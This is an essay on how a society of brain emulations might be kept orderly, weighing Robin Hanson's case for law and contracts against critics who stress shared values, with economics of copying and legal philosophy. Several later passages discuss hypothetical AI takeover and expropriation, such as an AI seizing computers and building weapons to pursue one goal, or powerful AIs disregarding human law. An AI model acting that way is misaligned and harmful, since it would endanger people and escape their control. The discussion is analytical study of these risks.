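# Law or shared values as the basis of order among emulated minds

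## What emulated minds are and why their government is a question

A brain emulation, also called an upload or an em, is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Nobody has built one, and researchers are still working on worms, fish and fruit flies. People have argued for more than thirty years about how a society of emulations would work, including how it should be governed, because a software mind could have many copies, think a thousand times faster than its original, wait in storage, and end when someone switches it off. The economist Robin Hanson holds that a common law of property and contract would do most to keep the peace, both among emulations and between them and biological people. Some critics reply that copies could coordinate through shared values without law, and others that good law depends on good values.

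Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared making an emulation to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of machine without rewriting it. A programmer who knows the programming language can port software without understanding what it does. Similarly, engineers might reproduce a brain while knowing only how its cells and the synapses that carry signals between them behave, and almost nothing about how the whole produces thought. The process has three steps. Scanning takes a preserved brain apart and records its cells and their connections. Modelling finds equations that give each cell's output for any input. Computing runs all the equations together on a machine and links them to a real or virtual body. Hanson includes the body because he expects a mind cut off from the world to go mad.

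*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations, which produce the original's behaviour through the same internal processes at some chosen level of biological detail, from simulations, which need only match the behaviour. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, while an emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none. An emulation would also have the rest of the person's traits, including their grudges, their loyalties and their wish to go on living.

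Scanning has gone furthest. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the largest whole-brain wiring map so far, which covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. As of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Reviewers spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron there, and at that rate a whole brain would take some 300 billion hours, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, though software is quickly cutting that figure. Modelling lags behind. A wiring map gives the number of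 connections between two cells but not their exact strength and delay, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. Recordings of living brains could supply this information, but no one has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to distinguish every spike.

The demonstrations make the field look somewhat further along than it is. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a fly-brain model steering a virtual body that walks to food, grooms itself and eats. Eon acknowledges in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Two weeks later, The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that other researchers had driven a virtual fly body with a network based on a worm's wiring. Lifelike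 movement is therefore weak evidence that the brain model behind it is right. Mineault says flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly. In 2024 a team at Fudan University ran a human-scale simulation of 86 billion simple model neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, but it ran at 1/120 of natural speed and its wiring was extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan. Stanford's new "digital twin" project, which The Transmitter covered in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), will train an AI model on imaging data from roughly 100 people, so it will not reproduce any one of them cell by cell. Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, still thinks that a human brain will run on a computer "likely in the next few decades" (*Building Brains on a Computer*).

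### Copying, speed, storage and deletion

If the technology works, the ability to copy minds will change the most. A machine reads the state of one emulation's brain and writes it into blank hardware, creating a second mind with the same memories, skills and attachments. The two then have different experiences and slowly diverge. The copy needs no childhood or schooling. Copies also fit badly into institutions that count people. Hanson asked in 1994 which copies a court should punish for the crime of one of them, and doubted that "one man, one vote" could survive unchanged. Copying also creates a new kind of theft. Pirates who steal a single copy of an emulation might make millions more and force them to work on hidden machines, and torturing them would leave no physical trace.

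Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times it. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed experiences almost three years in one calendar day. Its hardware for that day costs about a thousand times as much as it would at human speed, but the cost per experienced day is about the same. If a human parliament takes a month to respond to something these emulations do, they have about eighty-three years of experienced time to prepare for the response.

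An emulation can be backed up like any computer file. Hanson estimates that it could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of its own time. If an accident destroys its hardware, someone can load the latest archive into a new machine, which comes close to immortality for those who can pay. Archives also let people travel over a communication line, and let an employer or lender keep a trained worker on file at the peak of her abilities. But the stored person depends wholly on whoever holds the file.

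Deleting an emulation by stopping its program and erasing its archives ends that mind for good, unless it has living copies, in which case it loses only what it experienced since it split from them. Hanson likens this loss to forgetting a party because one was too drunk, and expects emulations who see it that way to multiply faster than those who see it as death. An emulation has to keep paying for its hardware, and one that runs out of money could lose the hardware it runs on. Which emulations survive would therefore depend largely on how much they earn.

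### Why free copying pushes pay down to the cost of upkeep

Hanson imagines that someone offers a contract lawyer a loan to buy a new brain and body for a copy of herself. The copy would start with no possessions and repay the loan from its wages. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. As long as contract lawyers earn more than a copy needs to repay the loan and have such a life, it makes sense for her and her copies to accept the same offer again. Copying stops only when another copy would earn no more than that.

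To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that hardware, energy, upkeep and loan payments cost $10,000 a year for each emulation, and that a market has 1,000 lawyers who each earn $100,000 a year. Suppose also that pay halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples, because lower prices attract clients with less valuable work.

| Lawyers | Pay per lawyer | Left over after upkeep | Total pay |
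|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $100 million |
| 4,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $200 million |
| 16,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 | $400 million |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $1 billion |

When there are 4,000 lawyers, a new copy still brings in $40,000 more than it costs, so somebody will pay to make one. Copying stops being profitable at 100,000 lawyers, when pay has fallen to the subsistence wage, which just covers what an emulation needs to keep running. Each lawyer then earns a tenth of the old rate, though the profession as a whole earns ten times as much. A biological lawyer who needs $40,000 for food and rent has to find another source of income.

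Most people would probably refuse to live like this or to let their copies do so, but that makes little difference, because copies of a few willing lawyers can fill the whole market. Hanson expects a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of one person. Emulations who want leisure and comfort make fewer copies, so those who value life even when it is hard become most of the population.

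A better objection is that copies could form a cartel. If all the copies of one lawyer agreed to limit their numbers and had no competitors, they would do best to stop at 25,000 copies, where each earns $20,000 and the surplus is largest. But other families of copies could undercut them and each other. Hanson's result therefore depends on competition. He expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once copies of about 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and there are about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

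The assumption most open to doubt is that nobody manages to restrict copying. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could do it, but answers that this would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. Wages also would not fall instantly, because employers take time to absorb new workers, and early emulations without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs long before janitors' jobs. Poverty also means something narrower for emulations than for humans. An emulation on a subsistence wage need not feel hunger, pain or sickness, and can spend its free time in a beautiful virtual house. But it has no financial margin, so a swindle or a spell without work that a salaried human would survive could leave it unable to pay for its next week of running.

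### The society of *The Age of Em*

*The Age of Em* describes a society based on this wage argument. Its main unit is the clan, which consists of all the emulations copied from one original human, directly or through other copies. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, whose members trust one another more than family members or identical twins do now. Each clan borrows, bargains and takes responsibility for debts as a group. Short-term copies, which Hanson calls spurs, do most of the work. An emulation copies itself in the morning, and the copy does a task that often takes about an hour of its own time, then retires or ends by the close of the working day. Typical emulations run about a thousand times faster than humans and live in a few hot, dense cities, and their economy doubles every few weeks.

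Biological humans live comfortably on investments at the edge of this society. The reasoning goes back to the 1994 essay. Wages fall but total wealth grows, so a person who owns an ordinary mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, can stop working and still get richer. People who own nothing but their ability to work lose out, and to help them Hanson suggests taxing emulations and their copies rather than banning them. The investors' comfort depends on emulations keeping their promise to repay loans, since much of the investors' income would come from those repayments. The emulations would be far poorer and faster than the humans they repay and, before long, far more numerous.

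Hanson presents all of this as a scenario. He assumes that emulations are cheap and then applies standard results from economics and other sciences, choosing each further assumption because it seems most likely or because it keeps the analysis simple. One of these assumptions is competitive markets with low regulation. A world that taxed, licensed or rationed copies could look quite different, so the book cannot by itself show that light regulation would work well.

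Few forecasts exist of when minds might be emulated, and the best-known recent ones cover the broader category of digital minds, meaning any computer systems capable of subjective experience. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, and 7 professional forecasters. The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimates for when this will have happened were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already find the subject plausible or important.

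These figures are for digital minds in general and do not forecast emulations. Participants judged brain simulations the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected AI built by machine learning to become capable of it first. The two categories also differ because a model that behaved exactly like its original but felt nothing would be an emulation but not a digital mind.

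The expected order of arrival is awkward for Hanson's scenario, in which emulations arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* goes further and argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If so, no employer would pay for 100,000 copies of a lawyer, and an emulation's market wage could fall below the cost of its upkeep instead of settling at that level. Much of the scenario's economic detail would then no longer apply, but the problem of order would still arise once any emulations could copy themselves, own property and do harm.

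In 1994, Hanson asked what would happen if emulations refused to repay their loans and took other capital by force. Humans would be tempting victims because they would be slow, rich and outnumbered. Other emulations would be tempting too, because a thief could put a stolen copy to work the same day. This raises the question of what would keep emulations from preying on one another and on humans.

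## What "law" and "shared values" mean in this dispute

Hanson bases order among emulated minds on law, while several of his critics base it on shared values. Each term can refer to more than one thing, and these things would work quite differently among emulations.

"Law" here means public rules with a recognised way to settle disputes and a means of enforcement. For example, a rule against running stolen copies is law if emulations can find out about it, someone has the authority to decide whether a particular copy is stolen, and the thief is then penalised.

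In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a society without legislatures, courts or officials. Its members know that they must not kill, steal or deceive, and they press one another to comply. Hart argues that these rules are not enough. Nobody can settle a doubt about what the rules are or change them deliberately, so they change only as slowly as habits do. Quarrels over whether someone broke a rule can go on forever because nobody has the power to decide. Hart's remedy is a second set of rules that establish which rules count, who may change them and who may judge a breach. He considers the lack of a judge much more serious than the lack of official punishment, and notes that many societies had judges long before they had anything like police.

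Hart thinks a group could do without all this only if it were small, held together by family ties and shared beliefs, and living in conditions that hardly change. Members of a clan of emulations are more closely related than the people of any village. But the clan could be enormous, and in Hanson's scenario the economy around it doubles every few weeks, so it meets only part of Hart's condition.

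Law can be enforced without a state. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, model a market with one seller, two buyers and no police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each buyer pays $100 a month for goods that cost the seller $60 to supply. Cheating one buyer saves the seller $60. If only that buyer stays away the next month, the seller loses $40 of profit and comes out ahead, but if both stay away, the seller loses $80. To deter cheating, both buyers must therefore join the boycott, so they have to agree on what counts as cheating. A guild or a group of village elders can give them a public answer without punishing anyone itself. Hadfield and Weingast cite medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places that apparently had legal order with no central enforcer.

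It makes sense to include enforcement in the definition of law here, because the argument over emulations is largely about what would restrain those who would rather not comply. Some philosophers would leave it out, and they may have a fair point about the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001) mentions the possibility of a well-meaning community that sets up a legal system and relies entirely on voluntary compliance.

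### Norms, orders and locked doors

Three other things can keep order and are easy to confuse with law. One is a social norm. Suppose the members of a clan come to frown on anyone who wakes an archived copy just for company. Hadfield and Weingast would not call this law, because nobody decided on it. They count an order as legal only if an identifiable body deliberately chose its content. If a clan council adopted the rule, heard complaints and withheld computing time from offenders, the clan would have a small legal system.

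Another is an order to a servant. An emulation whose employer owns her hardware may do as he tells her because he can switch her off. Hart compares this kind of situation to a robbery. The gunman's victim is obliged to hand over the money but has no obligation to do so, and laws, unlike the gunman's orders, commonly apply to the people who make them. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, also rejected coercion and chains of command as the marks of law, according to Liberty Fund's *Fuller and the Law*. He imagined a king, Rex, whose rules are secret, retroactive, inconsistent and made up for the occasion, and concluded that Rex never creates a legal system. The owner of a data centre could keep a society of emulations very orderly by ruling as Rex does, but that order would not be evidence for Hanson's view.

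The last is a limit that designers build into the world. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, in *What things regulate?*, lists four constraints on what a person does: law, social norms, the market and architecture. A red traffic light is a rule that drivers can break, while a concrete barrier gives them no choice about whether to obey. Brownsword (2016), in *Technological management and the rule of law*, asks whether the usual standards for good law can apply at all to an environment that technology manages in this way. An automated system does not necessarily impose this kind of limit. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* borrows Brownsword's distinction between machines that apply rules and technological management. A program that notices an unpaid debt and imposes a fine is applying a rule, whereas one that moves the money before the debtor can touch it has replaced the rule with a barrier.

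Architecture matters more to emulations than to humans because somebody programs the whole world they live in. A programmer can make burglary impossible in a virtual house. But a thief can still steal the physical machine that runs the house, and the programmer can unlock any of its doors, so something other than architecture has to restrain the programmer.

### Wanting the same kind of thing and wanting the same thing

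The researcher Katja Grace pointed out in an early reply to Hanson that "shared values" is ambiguous. Ann and Ben have self-regarding values of the same kind if Ann wants Ann to be safe and Ben wants Ben to be safe. They have common-goal values if both want the same state of the world, whoever benefits, such as Ann being safe. An old joke illustrates how values of the first kind can conflict. In it, Francis I of France pledges to want whatever his brother Charles V wants, but each wants Milan for himself.

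Grace agreed with Hanson that sharing self-regarding values does little for anyone. But she thought a common goal would in principle be far better than law and trade. A person can gain a lot by trading with the whole world economy, but would gain far more if everyone in it were devoted to making that person happy.

The self-regarding kind of agreement achieves little, even between identical copies. Suppose Ann's emulation copies herself, and an accident then leaves the two copies, A and B, with one machine that can run only one of them. Each can claim the machine or yield it. If only one claims it, that copy runs. If both yield, they draw lots. If both claim it, they fight, each with an even chance of winning, and the fight destroys 40% of the machine's value.

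If the copies have self-regarding values, each scores the outcome 10 if she runs on the undamaged machine and 0 if the other copy does. If they share a goal, such as finishing a vaccine that either could complete equally well, each scores the outcome 10 if either copy runs on the undamaged machine. The table gives the average score for A, then for B.

| What they do | Self-regarding values | Common goal |
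|---|---|---|
| Both yield and draw lots | 5, 5 | 10, 10 |
| A claims, B yields | 10, 0 | 10, 10 |
| A yields, B claims | 0, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Both claim and fight | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |

If the copies are self-regarding, A does better by claiming, no matter what B does. She gets 10 instead of 5 if B yields, and 3 instead of 0 if B claims. B is in the same position, so they fight and average 3 each, although drawing lots would have given them an average of 5 each. Their values are identical, but "me" refers to a different person in each of them. If they have a common goal, neither ever gains by claiming, so they have no reason to fight.

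Law would change the copies' payoffs but leave them as selfish as before. If a court could reliably impose a penalty worth 6 on anyone who claimed the machine, claiming would bring A only 4 if B yielded and −3 if B claimed. Both would then prefer to yield, and they would draw lots.

A common goal does not guarantee peace either. The table assumes that the copies agree about the facts, but they may not. Suppose that both want the vaccine, but each is sure that her own approach would give a result worth 10 and the other's only 2. If B yields, A expects 10 from claiming and 6 from drawing lots. If B claims, A expects 3.6 from fighting and 2 from yielding. The same is true for B, so they fight again, even though both want the vaccine. Hanson says in *Shulman On Superorgs* that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination, and disagreement about the facts is one way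 this could happen.

Philosophers have had a version of this argument about morally perfect people. James Madison wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, disagreed, because perfectly moral people could still differ about how far a principle extends or how it applies to a case. The blog post *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?* objects that good people would recognise one another as good and settle such disagreements peacefully without being forced to. In the vaccine example, both copies prefer drawing lots to fighting, so they could agree to draw lots. Kavka replies to proposals like this that someone who ranks another value above keeping promises will break the agreement when that value is at stake, and that enforcing the agreement by coercion amounts to government. I expect fresh copies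 to do better than Kavka's morally perfect people because they start with the same beliefs as well as the same goals, but their evidence begins to differ as soon as they take up different tasks.

### Why a scan does not bring shared values with it

An emulation has the values of the person whose brain it was modeled on. Emulations would therefore share human values with one another and with the rest of humanity in the self-regarding sense. Most people want to survive, to have some standing among their peers and to see their own children do well. But Ann's wish for her own children to do well does not help Ben's children, and two emulations of different people would compete for hardware much as A and B do.

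People have always lived among others with human values, and they have always needed locks and police. This is decent evidence that the values humans share are not enough to keep order among strangers, though it does not show that they share none. Most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness and would not rob a neighbour who forgot to lock the door, so locks are needed mainly because of a minority.

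With emulations the minority might not stay small, because a burglar with enough stolen hardware could copy herself until she made up most of a town. So a level of decency that works tolerably well among humans might not be enough among emulations.

### Two ways of being law-abiding

An emulation might obey the law because she values obedience for itself or because obeying benefits her. The two motives are hard to tell apart while enforcement works. But if she obeys because it benefits her, she will steal a file from a rival's unguarded archive when she knows that nobody would ever trace the theft.

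Hart similarly distinguishes people who use a rule as a standard for their own and others' conduct from people who attend to it only as a sign of likely punishment. He thinks a loosely organised society can survive only if the second group is a minority, since otherwise its members would have too little pressure to fear. His distinction differs slightly, because people can accept a rule as a standard for many reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hart never made clear what such acceptance consists of. In his theory, a society has a legal system only if at least its officials regard the basic rules as worth following and don't just obey when it benefits them.

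In a 2009 blog post, Hanson argued that people should care more about whether future robots are law-abiding than about whether they have the right values. A reader replied in the comments that if engineers can build robots to value obedience to the law, there is no obvious reason not to give them other values too, such as non-violence. On this view, respect for law is itself a value, and Hanson has picked one value to install and left out the rest.

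The objection assumes that designers would have to install respect for law, and that they can choose what the robot values. The first assumption fails if the robot obeys out of self-interest. Any creature that wants to keep running, and that could lose its hardware as punishment for theft, already has a reason not to steal.

The second assumption is plausible for robots but mostly fails for emulations. Engineers who copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought cannot give it new loyalties, so the emulation keeps whatever loyalties the person had.

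They could still choose whom to scan and which copies to keep. Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how they might do this. Testers would put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software for signs of their loyalties, and copy the saved states they trust. They could also try different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies, or alter the software to imitate drugs and surgery, though Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. Anyone who can select for honesty about contracts in this way can presumably select for kindness too. So the objection does apply to emulations, but less strongly, because selection works only on traits that some human already has or that training can bring out, and it requires someone in a position to select.

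Hanson's best argument for law, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, is that getting people to peacefully accept the terms of their lives as emulations would take some selection, but probably much less than producing devotion to a group. He adds that evolution and culture have long been fitting human minds to loyal teams, so pushing further in that direction would probably weaken other abilities, perhaps mental agility. He has no measurements for either claim. The comparison seems right for ordinary obligations, since most people pay their rent but few would sacrifice their lives for the person they owe. But the terms Hanson has in mind include agreeing, before the copy exists, that its life will end when it can no longer pay to live, and keeping that promise is much closer to self-sacrifice than paying rent is.

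### From pure law to pure shared values

The positions in this dispute fall along a scale. At one end, every emulation wants only its own good, and order depends entirely on rules with penalties. The traders in Hadfield and Weingast's model belong at this end, since the model does not assume that anyone inherently wants to behave well. At the other end, everyone wants the same outcome, so no penalties are needed.

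Hanson is near the law end, though he expects emulations copied from the same intensely trained worker to coordinate a little better because they have similar values. Grace is close to him. She valued a common goal more than he did but still expected law to matter more in practice, partly because outsiders can check conduct more easily than motives. Her reply made an exception for a first AI so powerful that only its programmer had any say. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* she recalls thinking that law would protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were, and says she has since moved somewhat towards Hanson's view. The sociologist James Hughes, who debated Hanson's 1994 essay with him, is around the middle, with those who accept the need for law but think good law depends on good values.

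Shulman is closest to the other end. His central idea is the superorganism, a group of related emulations each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. The members need not agree about everything. Some might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, while others might fear it as death but accept it as a soldier does. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs* argued, conversely, that if all emulations believe the individual is paramount, their agreement gives them little of a superorganism's advantage.

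Shulman, too, relies on rules, and suggests that rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through joint inspection teams with copies from each side. He and Hanson both expect shared values to help hold some groups together and rules to govern dealings between groups. Much of their disagreement is about how large the groups could get. Shulman describes one saved mind copied billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. Hanson thinks Shulman has shown, at most, that the groups might be somewhat larger than today's organisations.

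## The argument that law matters more than values

However large such groups become, their members will have to live alongside outsiders who want other things. Hanson's case for relying on law in those dealings goes back to *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post about law-abiding robots on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones with lower status than humans. At a workshop around the same time, most of two dozen experts were willing to accept robots of vast ability and high status, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed what matters most, which is that the robots obey the law.

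His argument compares future minds with foreigners:

1. Someone who had to move abroad would look for a country where they could prosper and where theft and violence were rare. They would not choose it by its people's answers to a survey of values.
2. The same goes for choosing whom to let in. A country does best to admit capable, law-abiding people with whom the natives can trade.
3. If newcomers get what they want mainly by trade, under a law that both sides accept, their other values make little difference to the natives.
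4. Future minds will be to humans as foreigners are, at first like immigrants and later like the people of a country where humans go to retire.
5. Humans should therefore care most about sharing an acceptable law with future minds, and should tolerate a wide range of values in them.

Hanson writes about robots in general, but he comes closest to emulations when he asks the students what should happen if he became a robot himself. They answer that he should lose all human privileges. The comparison with foreigners suits emulations better than most robots, because an emulation was once a member of the society it joins and already speaks the language and knows what a contract is.

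The fourth step covers two periods. In the first, robots are not vastly more capable than humans. Humans still have skills to sell and should want the robots to be as capable as possible, since capable partners produce more. In the second, humans have little to offer and live on their savings, like retirees who have moved abroad, so they mostly need the robots to respect their property. With emulations, the first period could be short, because copying them would quickly push wages down.

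### What a neighbour's values still affect

Hanson supports the first premise only by asking readers what they would do in the migrant's place. Real migrants often ask whether their new neighbours would tolerate their religion or let their daughters study. He could reply that a decent law would settle both matters, whatever the neighbours privately think. But a law that protects a religious minority is unlikely to last among people who all hate that minority, so a migrant who picks a country for its law usually gets the values that support it as well, and then doesn't need to know which matters more. A society of emulations could keep the law without those values, since copies of a few dozen people could replace the population in which the law grew up.

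Hanson allows several exceptions to the third premise, including competition for scarce goods. A keen hiker has reason to dislike neighbours who crowd her trails but gains from neighbours who share her taste in food, because more shops will then stock it. Both effects could be much stronger among emulations. If a virtual house costs $1 million to design and almost nothing to reproduce, a million copies of an emulation with the same taste can each have it for about a dollar. But the copies also compete for hardware, electricity and cooling, and any two who want the same job are each other's closest rivals.

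Another exception is what Hanson calls meddling preferences, meaning wishes about how other people live. Someone might hate that short-term copies end every evening, even though the copies agreed to it and she never meets them. Property and contract law doesn't help her unless she can pay the copies to live differently.

The remaining exceptions are that immigrants might vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper, especially if each copy has a vote, or might revolt if they are very unhappy. These are larger concessions than Hanson's brief mention suggests, because whether people would overturn a law or revolt against it depends a good deal on what they want. Hanson expects the typical emulation to put up with a subsistence wage while idle humans grow rich, because employers mostly copy people who find such a life worth living. In that case, peace depends partly on which values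 employers select, even if nobody selects for kindness to humans.

### The exchange with David Chalmers

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers took the view that Hanson had criticised at the workshop. He argued that if a powerful system smarter than any human had the wrong values, people should expect a disaster by their own standards. Even if the system valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he would not expect humans to survive in the long run. In a footnote, he replied to Hanson's post that a system much more powerful than humans, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants.

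Chalmers was less worried about emulations, which would probably have the same basic values as the people they came from. But he noted that the ordinary wish to survive might lead emulations to care more about emulations than other people do. He expected such differences to grow if designers made many emulations of one person or adjusted an emulation's values after setting it up.

Hanson replied in April 2010 with *Seek Peace, Not Values*, also on Overcoming Bias. He accused Chalmers of an "unhealthy obsession with foreigner values" and said Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond three familiar reasons for fearing foreigners.

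Hanson begins with the fear of strangers. He explains this fear by saying that our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, so killing an unexpected stranger was probably the safest policy. People have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between parties who look and act very differently. The parties need to know what behaviour to expect from one another and to have translatable languages, but they can otherwise value different things.

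The next fear is that richer people will outbid one's family. When cars replaced horses, people who loved working with horses could expect lower relative wages, but the horses did far worse because most could not earn their keep. Hanson uses houses with a sea view as an example of a scarce good, and points out that competition gets worse as other people's tastes become more similar to one's own. Someone who loves the sea should therefore hope that the rich prefer mountains. Another worry is that rich newcomers might price one's descendants out of existence. Hanson answers that modest savings and secure property would be enough to support many of them.

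That answer depends heavily on secure property. Hanson expects asset values to double about as fast as the economy. If that takes a month, $1,000 of shares grows to about $4 million in a year. The owner may still be unable to afford the sea view, because everyone else's shares have grown just as much, but she can buy plenty of food. If someone takes her shares, she has nothing to fall back on, and anyone who never owned shares is in the position of the horses. Hanson says in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016) that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

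Hanson does take war and theft seriously. He thinks people have become much better at preventing them over the last few centuries, mainly by finding ways to make commitments and monitor important acts, and that empathy for distant foreigners contributed little. So he would put more effort into those methods and less into making robots resemble their makers.

Hanson's examples of peace with foreigners are a good answer to the idea that difference is dangerous in itself. Most people are more or less indifferent to most foreigners, and they trade with one another anyway. But Chalmers's indifferent system is also far stronger than everyone else, while Hanson's examples mostly involve parties who can hurt each other or have something to sell.

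### The same institutions for both groups

Readers took Hanson to be saying that robots are harmless or that their values make no difference, so he added a note to the post with practical advice. He advised people to try to live intermingled with the newcomers, so that many alliances cut across the line between "them" and "us". He also advised each group to keep the peace among its own members with the same institutions it uses to deal with the other group, or similar ones.

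Suppose emulations settle their own debts in the same court that hears claims by humans. An emulation who wants to cheat a human lender would then have to corrupt a court that also protects her own savings. If humans had a separate court, emulations could ignore it and lose little.

Hanson gave the same advice about emulations in 1994. He observed that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, some of whom are their best friends, while neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities and slaves have all fought the groups they lived apart from. He therefore warned against banishing emulations to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. Two legal scholars, Salib and Goldstein (2026), make a related case about AI. They use game theory to argue that under current law, humans and AIs each do best to disempower or destroy the other first, and that letting AIs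 make contracts, hold property and sue would reduce the danger. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, also gives priority to law as a way of aligning AI systems with human aims.

Hanson's own scenario makes the advice about intermingling hard to follow. His emulations live in hot, dense cities that are probably inhospitable to biological humans. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience a wait of nearly seventeen minutes for each second a human took to reply. Hanson expects even emulations to split by speed into status classes and perhaps separate districts. Shared courts and markets therefore look more feasible than shared neighbourhoods, although someone would have to decide whose speed a trial should follow.

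Clans might give humans some of the protection that intermingling was supposed to give. A commenter on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends Hanson by noting that clever people could in principle defeat everyone else but do not think of themselves as a side. Emulations might likewise be loyal to a clan, a firm or a city and feel little solidarity with emulations in general, which would make a united attack on humans harder to organise. But such loyalties would give humans less protection from a single very large clan, which might be more united than any human nation.

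### Paying later generations to stay loyal

In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a comment on Chalmers for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Hanson treated the problem as a conflict between generations. Older generations want younger ones to support them when they grow weak and to keep some of their loyalties, such as to a religion or a nation. He thought Chalmers's worries about superintelligent machines were versions of these two wishes, and that strict enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts was the most promising way to meet them.

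Retirement contracts already exist. People save while they are productive, and strangers usually pay them what they are owed in old age, though crime, fraud, taxes or inflation sometimes reduce it. Bequest contracts would go further and let the dead pay the living to keep up particular loyalties. If Ann invests $10,000 at 5% a year, the fund will be worth about $173 million in 200 years, and its trustees could pay emulations to run a hospital for biological humans. Courts today enforce few such terms because people dislike "dead hands" controlling later generations, so Hanson is asking for the law to be changed as well as enforced. He hopes that once such contracts were an old and settled practice, descendants would hesitate to break them for fear of unraveling the rest of contract law.

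A fund like Ann's pays for conduct. A court can check whether the hospital is open, but it would struggle to enforce a clause requiring emulations to care about humans, and the emulations may close the hospital once the money runs out. Hanson compares this with Chalmers's ideal, which is to build AI systems that provably have benign values and provably pass them on to every system they create. He thinks that even attempting such a proof would take strict controls and regimentation, and that contracts would be easier and safer. Hanson chose a demanding alternative for this comparison, since Chalmers had called the proof an ideal to aim for and doubted that the first such systems would meet it.

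Hanson also suggests that copying minds might keep values more stable than raising children does. But in his 1994 essay he expects investors to look for the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because their copies would be the most likely to repay their loans. Values could then stay the same from copy to copy while the typical emulation's values moved far from the human average.

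Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the comparison with old and young people fails because the difference in power is enormous. Humans might not be able to offer the stronger systems enough to outweigh what those systems could gain in other ways, and the systems might have little incentive to respect human law. Whether either problem arises would depend on the systems' values, so people who followed Hanson's plan would still need to keep those values within an appropriate range. Chalmers added that even fairly similar values might not be enough, as meetings between indigenous and invading societies show.

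That example also counts against Hanson's own hopes for emulations. The invaders were human, and whatever basic values they shared with the people they invaded did not stop them from taking land. Carlsmith's criticism is closer to the footnote about ants: he says Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives would still restrain AIs that held most of the hard power.

Hanson conceded in the 2012 comment that his approach might not work in every scenario. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi guesses from the history of conquest that expropriation is more likely if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society than if many kinds of AI grow up gradually inside mixed organisations. For emulations, how sudden the change is may depend on which technology arrives last. Hanson expects people to see it coming if they are only waiting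 for cheaper computers or better scans, but to be surprised by a late breakthrough in cell models. He therefore has good reason to recommend speeding up work on cell models, which still lags.

### Conduct that outsiders can check

Grace gave a different reason for preferring rules. People may know what an agent much more capable than themselves wants without knowing how the agent will pursue that goal, and it may harm other things they care about along the way. Similarly, someone playing chess against a grandmaster can predict that they will lose but not which moves will beat them. Grace imagines an AI that has just one human wish, to settle a mathematical question called P versus NP. It might build weapons and seize computers to speed up the work, because nobody had told it that people also want to stay alive.

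One remedy would be to give the agent all human values, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had them, because they could not work out what a good agent of that ability would do. If the agent pushed someone in front of a train, it might have calculated that this would save many others, or it might have wanted that person dead. To find out, an observer would have to trust the agent's information and redo its calculations. An observer could much more easily establish that the agent had broken a rule against pushing people in front of trains.

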